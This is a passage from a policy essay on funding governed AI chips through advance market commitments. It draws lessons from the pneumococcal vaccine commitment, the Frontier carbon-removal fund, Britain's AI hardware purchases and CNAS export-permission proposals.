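In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The commitment opened in 2009 under GAVI, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers competed for ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the $1.5 billion subsidised the first doses on top of that price. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the expected need of 200 million, so each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

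By the end of the 2010s, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives, according to Kremer and colleagues. At the initial prices, each year of healthy life gained cost only $83.

It is much less clear how much of this the commitment caused. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed in 2007, and vaccines for the strains in poor countries were in late clinical trials. The sponsors therefore mostly had to persuade manufacturers to build enough capacity to supply customers who could pay very little, rather than to invent a vaccine.

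The best evidence that the advance commitment for pneumococcal vaccine worked is a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI bought over a similar period without one. Coverage in GAVI countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised against pneumococcus if coverage had risen as slowly as it did for rotavirus.

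This compares only two vaccines, which differed in other ways. *Unjournal evals advance market commitments*, a note on the paper for a project that arranges public reviews of research, calls such estimates "spreadsheet empirics". The three economists had also helped to design the commitment. They concede that there is no valid counterfactual, but answer that the vaccine was such good value that even a small chance of speeding it up justified the money. That answer is convincing for vaccines but applies poorly to governed chips, because nobody has measured the benefit of a governed chip.

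### The carbon-removal fund

Frontier is a fund through which companies such as Stripe and Google pay for carbon dioxide to be removed from the air and stored. It started in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030, and in June 2026 it added $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

By October 2026 the fund's buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons, an average of $370 a ton. Frontier's *Progress* page lists 91,837 tons delivered, or 5% of the amount contracted. Many of the contracts run for years, so the low figure isn't a sign of failure yet, but Frontier warns that some tons may never be delivered.

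Frontier counts hundreds of carbon-removal companies today, compared with about a dozen in 2022, and more than 350 other corporate buyers have entered the market. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, so Frontier's record as a first customer is more persuasive evidence of its effect. According to its *Annual update 2024*, by the end of 2024 Frontier's buyers had been the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies from which they bought small amounts in advance, and the first to sign a large contract with 9 of 11 more mature suppliers.

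Frontier pays those two groups differently. A team still piloting its technology can get roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million, mostly upfront. A supplier ready to expand signs a contract for $10 million to $50 million and, as Frontier explains to applicants, gets paid only if it delivers. These larger contracts made up $254 million of the $264 million that buyers committed in 2025, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2025*.

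Neither precedent shows that a promise to pay on delivery can bring a distant technology into existence, because the vaccine makers were close to finishing and Frontier pays its least developed suppliers in advance. Kremer and colleagues found in their formal model that the best design for a commitment depends heavily on how far along the product is. For a distant product, the sponsor mainly has to encourage research, while for a nearly finished one it mainly has to get enough of the product made.

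Software location checks are nearly ready, since Nvidia already runs them. A FlexHEG is much further off, so a commitment to buy it would be more like one for the malaria vaccine that economists first had in mind than one for the pneumococcal vaccine that donors chose. A sponsor would probably have to copy Frontier by paying several small teams upfront for prototypes, then offering delivery contracts to those whose designs withstood an attack.

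### Britain's first-customer promise

On 21 November 2025, Britain's AI minister told a House of Lords committee in a letter that the government would act as "first customer" for British AI hardware companies. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, Narayan (2025) promised up to £100 million, subject to due diligence, to buy chips for public supercomputers once companies met a performance benchmark.

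In June 2026 the UK government raised the sum to £150 million in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) and specified chips for inference, which means running finished AI models rather than training them. On 6 December it announced contracts worth £146.8 million with the companies Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Their hardware will go into a £750 million supercomputer for researchers. Its first phase should open in early 2028, according to *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology seeking a site for the machine.

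The benchmark concerns performance, and the UK government does not appear to have asked the companies for location verification, workload attestation or tamper protection. It is paying for hardware security separately, through an £18 million research programme that covers areas such as memory security. It is especially keen on CHERI, a British technology that builds protection against memory errors into the processor itself. CHERI could make the firmware of a guarantee processor harder to hack, but it would not prevent the owner from physically tampering with the hardware.

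Even so, the episode is encouraging for anyone who wants a government to make this kind of promise. Ministers went from a letter to signed contracts in just over a year, and the sum grew in that time, though they had planned to award the contracts in the summer. One department made the pledge and another announced the contracts, so the promise survived at least some reshuffling in Whitehall.

This arrangement is looser than the vaccine commitment, however. The government chose three companies by name, whereas a pure commitment would pay anyone who passed the test. It had also invested in OLIX and Fractile through its Sovereign AI fund, so it was backing particular companies with push funding as well as orders.

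The amount is also small by industry standards. Fractile raised £165 million from investors in May 2026, more than all three companies together will receive from the commitment. The £146.8 million also has to pay for the hardware itself, while the $420 million in the hypothetical example was only the premium. A first order of this size can win a start-up some credibility with other customers, but it would not persuade Nvidia to redesign its chips.

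The government will have another chance to ask for governance features when it buys specialised hardware for the supercomputer's second phase, which should open in the 2029–30 financial year. It plans to spend a further £250 million on that hardware. Britain is also putting at least £20 million more into its Scaling Inference Lab, which tests new AI hardware on realistic work. The lab could measure how much a governance feature slowed the chips down, but someone else would have to test their security by attacking them. Since the government already controls the supercomputer, the purchase would be useful mainly as a demonstration.

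### Export permission in place of money

In January 2024, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department make "advance export market commitments", promising chipmakers future access to foreign markets if they built specified security features into their export-controlled chips. The department could agree not to extend controls to new countries, or stop presuming that it will refuse licences for lower-risk customers in China. It could also replace broad controls with narrower ones aimed at particular users and uses. The required features would vary by market, depending on the attacks expected there.

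CNAS argues that this would pay for research and development without public money, because export controls cost chipmakers so much revenue. The figures in the invented example support this. A premium of $4,200 per chip on 100,000 chips leaves the chipmaker with $400 million after the added manufacturing cost. Permission to sell 100,000 more chips, each earning a profit of $28,000 before the same added cost, would bring in $2.78 billion. Even with a 50% chance of failure, about 14,400 extra sales would justify spending $200 million on the feature.

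Unlike a premium, market access also addresses a chipmaker's fear that a governance feature will lose it foreign customers, because adding the feature lets it sell to more of them. Access to an open market can also keep bringing in revenue for years, whereas a premium stops when the sponsor's money runs out. Petrie and colleagues likewise expect American export controls to be one of the two main forces behind the development of FlexHEG components, along with demand for better protection of AI models.

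But access is worth much less in a shortage, when the chipmaker can already sell everything it makes and new customers would at best let it charge more. The offer would be most attractive when chips were plentiful, but a chipmaker has to decide years in advance, without knowing whether chips will be scarce.

The proposal also carries a security risk. Under a purchase commitment, the sponsor keeps its money if a chip fails the test. But if a chip passes, goes to a risky market and then proves easy to tamper with, the government has helped the people it wanted to keep chips from. CNAS would limit this risk by relying on the mechanisms in easier settings first, with licences that depend on both the destination and the chip's security features. It also wants the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to run red teams.

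The Commerce Department does not appear to have taken up the idea, and any recommendations it made under the June text of the Chip Security Act would not be binding.

A firmer promise might not be worth much either, judging by the H20. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to sell that chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, but within weeks Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the alleged backdoors. An American promise of access to China therefore also depends on the Chinese government, which would not have signed it. Congress could also override the Commerce Department by passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China.

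### Writing the specification

A sponsor that writes its specification too early may pay for the wrong thing, because a contract signed now for delivery in 2030 would have to fit chips that nobody has designed yet. The sponsor can reduce this risk by specifying what an attacker must not be able to do and letting engineers choose the parts.

An advance commitment could also cover partial versions of the system at first. Petrie and colleagues expect that early FlexHEGs may have to be less secure and use simpler rules. Paying a smaller premium for a partial version would keep firms working on the technology, whereas a single demanding standard might deter them all.

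Kremer and colleagues warn that firms will lobby for a specification that includes their own approach and excludes their rivals', and that firms with a product close to market have the strongest reason to lobby. Politicians also tend to prefer products that will arrive while they are still in office. For governed chips, both pressures favour location checks. A sponsor could easily end up paying Nvidia a premium for software that Nvidia already gives away. The economists suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money, or launching commitments for a few easy targets and a few distant ones together.

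A sponsor could start small before there is a standard for tamper protection. When Frontier began in 2022, there were no independent registries or agreed methods for measuring permanent carbon removal. Early buyers gave people a reason to work out the measurements, and Frontier reports that registries have since verified deliveries for all the major approaches. A few $1 million orders for prototype enclosures could similarly help produce a test for tamper protection, though it would be reckless to promise $420 million before anyone had agreed on one.

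### Paying for security that nobody can prove

Carbon removal can be measured at least roughly, and a trial can measure how well a vaccine works, but a failed attack on a chip shows only that those attackers couldn't break it with the time and tools they had. TEE.fail defeated processors that were already on sale. A sponsor that had paid for their security on delivery would have had no way to get its money back.

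The sponsor could hold back part of the premium, for example by paying 70% on delivery and the rest three years later if nobody has broken the feature. A chipmaker that sees a one-in-three chance of a break would then want a headline premium of about $4,670 instead of $4,200. The increase seems a fair price for giving the chipmaker a reason to care what happens after the sale. But the chipmaker would also have a reason to dispute every reported flaw, so the contract would have to specify who decides what counts as a break.

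A sponsor could also pay a low premium for a chip that defeats an owner who fears being caught and a much higher premium for one that defeats an owner who doesn't. These tiers would fit the adversarial settings that CNAS distinguishes, and a laboratory wouldn't have to answer yes or no to a question that has no such answer.

### One dominant supplier

Nvidia could collect the whole fund while governing very few chips a year. Kremer and colleagues show that this can happen when a commitment pays a fixed subsidy per vaccine dose. A monopolist that builds a small factory eventually collects all the money, and building a bigger one would only let it collect sooner. A chipmaker could similarly deliver 10,000 governed chips a year for ten years and collect the same $420 million as one that delivered 100,000 at once. By the end of the ten years, most of those chips would be too old to matter at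 the frontier.

The vaccine sponsors avoided this by giving each firm a share of the fund in proportion to the yearly supply it promised. A chip sponsor could do the same, or pay only if the feature came in every chip of a new generation. The sponsor would also need some control over the base price, because a chipmaker without serious competitors could raise that price and collect more than the premium. GAVI could insist on $3.50 a dose because it was buying for countries that would otherwise have bought very little. Nvidia already has customers waiting to buy, so it would probably refuse a price cap.

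Sponsors could instead reserve some of the money for other suppliers. The vaccine sponsors did this, which may have encouraged the Serum Institute of India to enter in 2019 with a vaccine at a reported $2 a dose. But splitting the order makes going first less attractive. If a chipmaker expects a rival to take half of the 100,000 chips, the premium it needs per chip rises from $4,200 to $8,200. Kremer and colleagues think this tradeoff is hardest for products that are still far off, where the first success matters most. For FlexHEG, it may be better to leave the AI chip out of the contract and buy the guarantee processor or the enclosure from whoever can make it.

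### Will the sponsor still pay?

A chipmaker has to multiply its chance of technical success by the chance that the sponsor keeps its word. If it puts the second chance at 80%, the premium in the example rises from $4,200 to $5,200. The sponsor pays that increase, so it has a direct interest in making its commitment binding.

American agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so a credible commitment would need Congress to set aside the whole sum at the start. Several governments could pay into a common account, as a group of donors did for the vaccine. For chips meant to support a treaty, the governments would first have to agree on the specification and on a laboratory they all trusted, which could take longer than building the chip.

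Companies can make commitments that don't depend on elections, and Frontier is prepared to sign contracts that run as late as 2040. Google and Anthropic are both taking part in its latest round. AI companies could make similar commitments to buy the physical security they already want, though probably not features that let a regulator check on them.

### If a mandate comes anyway

A sponsor may also pay for work that a law would soon have forced the chipmaker to do without payment. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a mandate that would require the same $200 million of development. Because the chipmaker has a 40% chance of having to spend the money anyway, the commitment has to cover only 60% of it, or $120 million. That takes an offer of $2,600 per chip. A sponsor that ignored the possible mandate and offered $4,200 per chip would overpay by $160 million if the project succeeded.

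Cancelling the premium as soon as a mandate takes effect would save the sponsor little. The chipmaker would go back to asking for $4,200 in the remaining cases, and the sponsor's expected bill would fall only from $130 million to $126 million. To save more, the sponsor would have to recognize that a mandate is likely and offer less, which is difficult when the chipmaker's lobbyists know more about the mandate's chances than the sponsor does.

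Frontier wants governments to take over as the main source of demand, and its buyers are paying for the years until that happens. Under its new rules, it will sign a deal only if it can see where long-term demand will come from, such as regulation or government purchases. A sponsor of governed chips should probably worry more about a lack of long-term demand than about overpaying, because if no mandate ever came, chipmakers could drop the feature as soon as the premium stopped.

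The risk of overpaying also varies by feature and is greatest for software location checks, which the Chip Security Act may soon require anyway. On the June timetable, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, so a mandate would be unlikely to make a sponsor's spending on enclosures or guarantee processors before then unnecessary.
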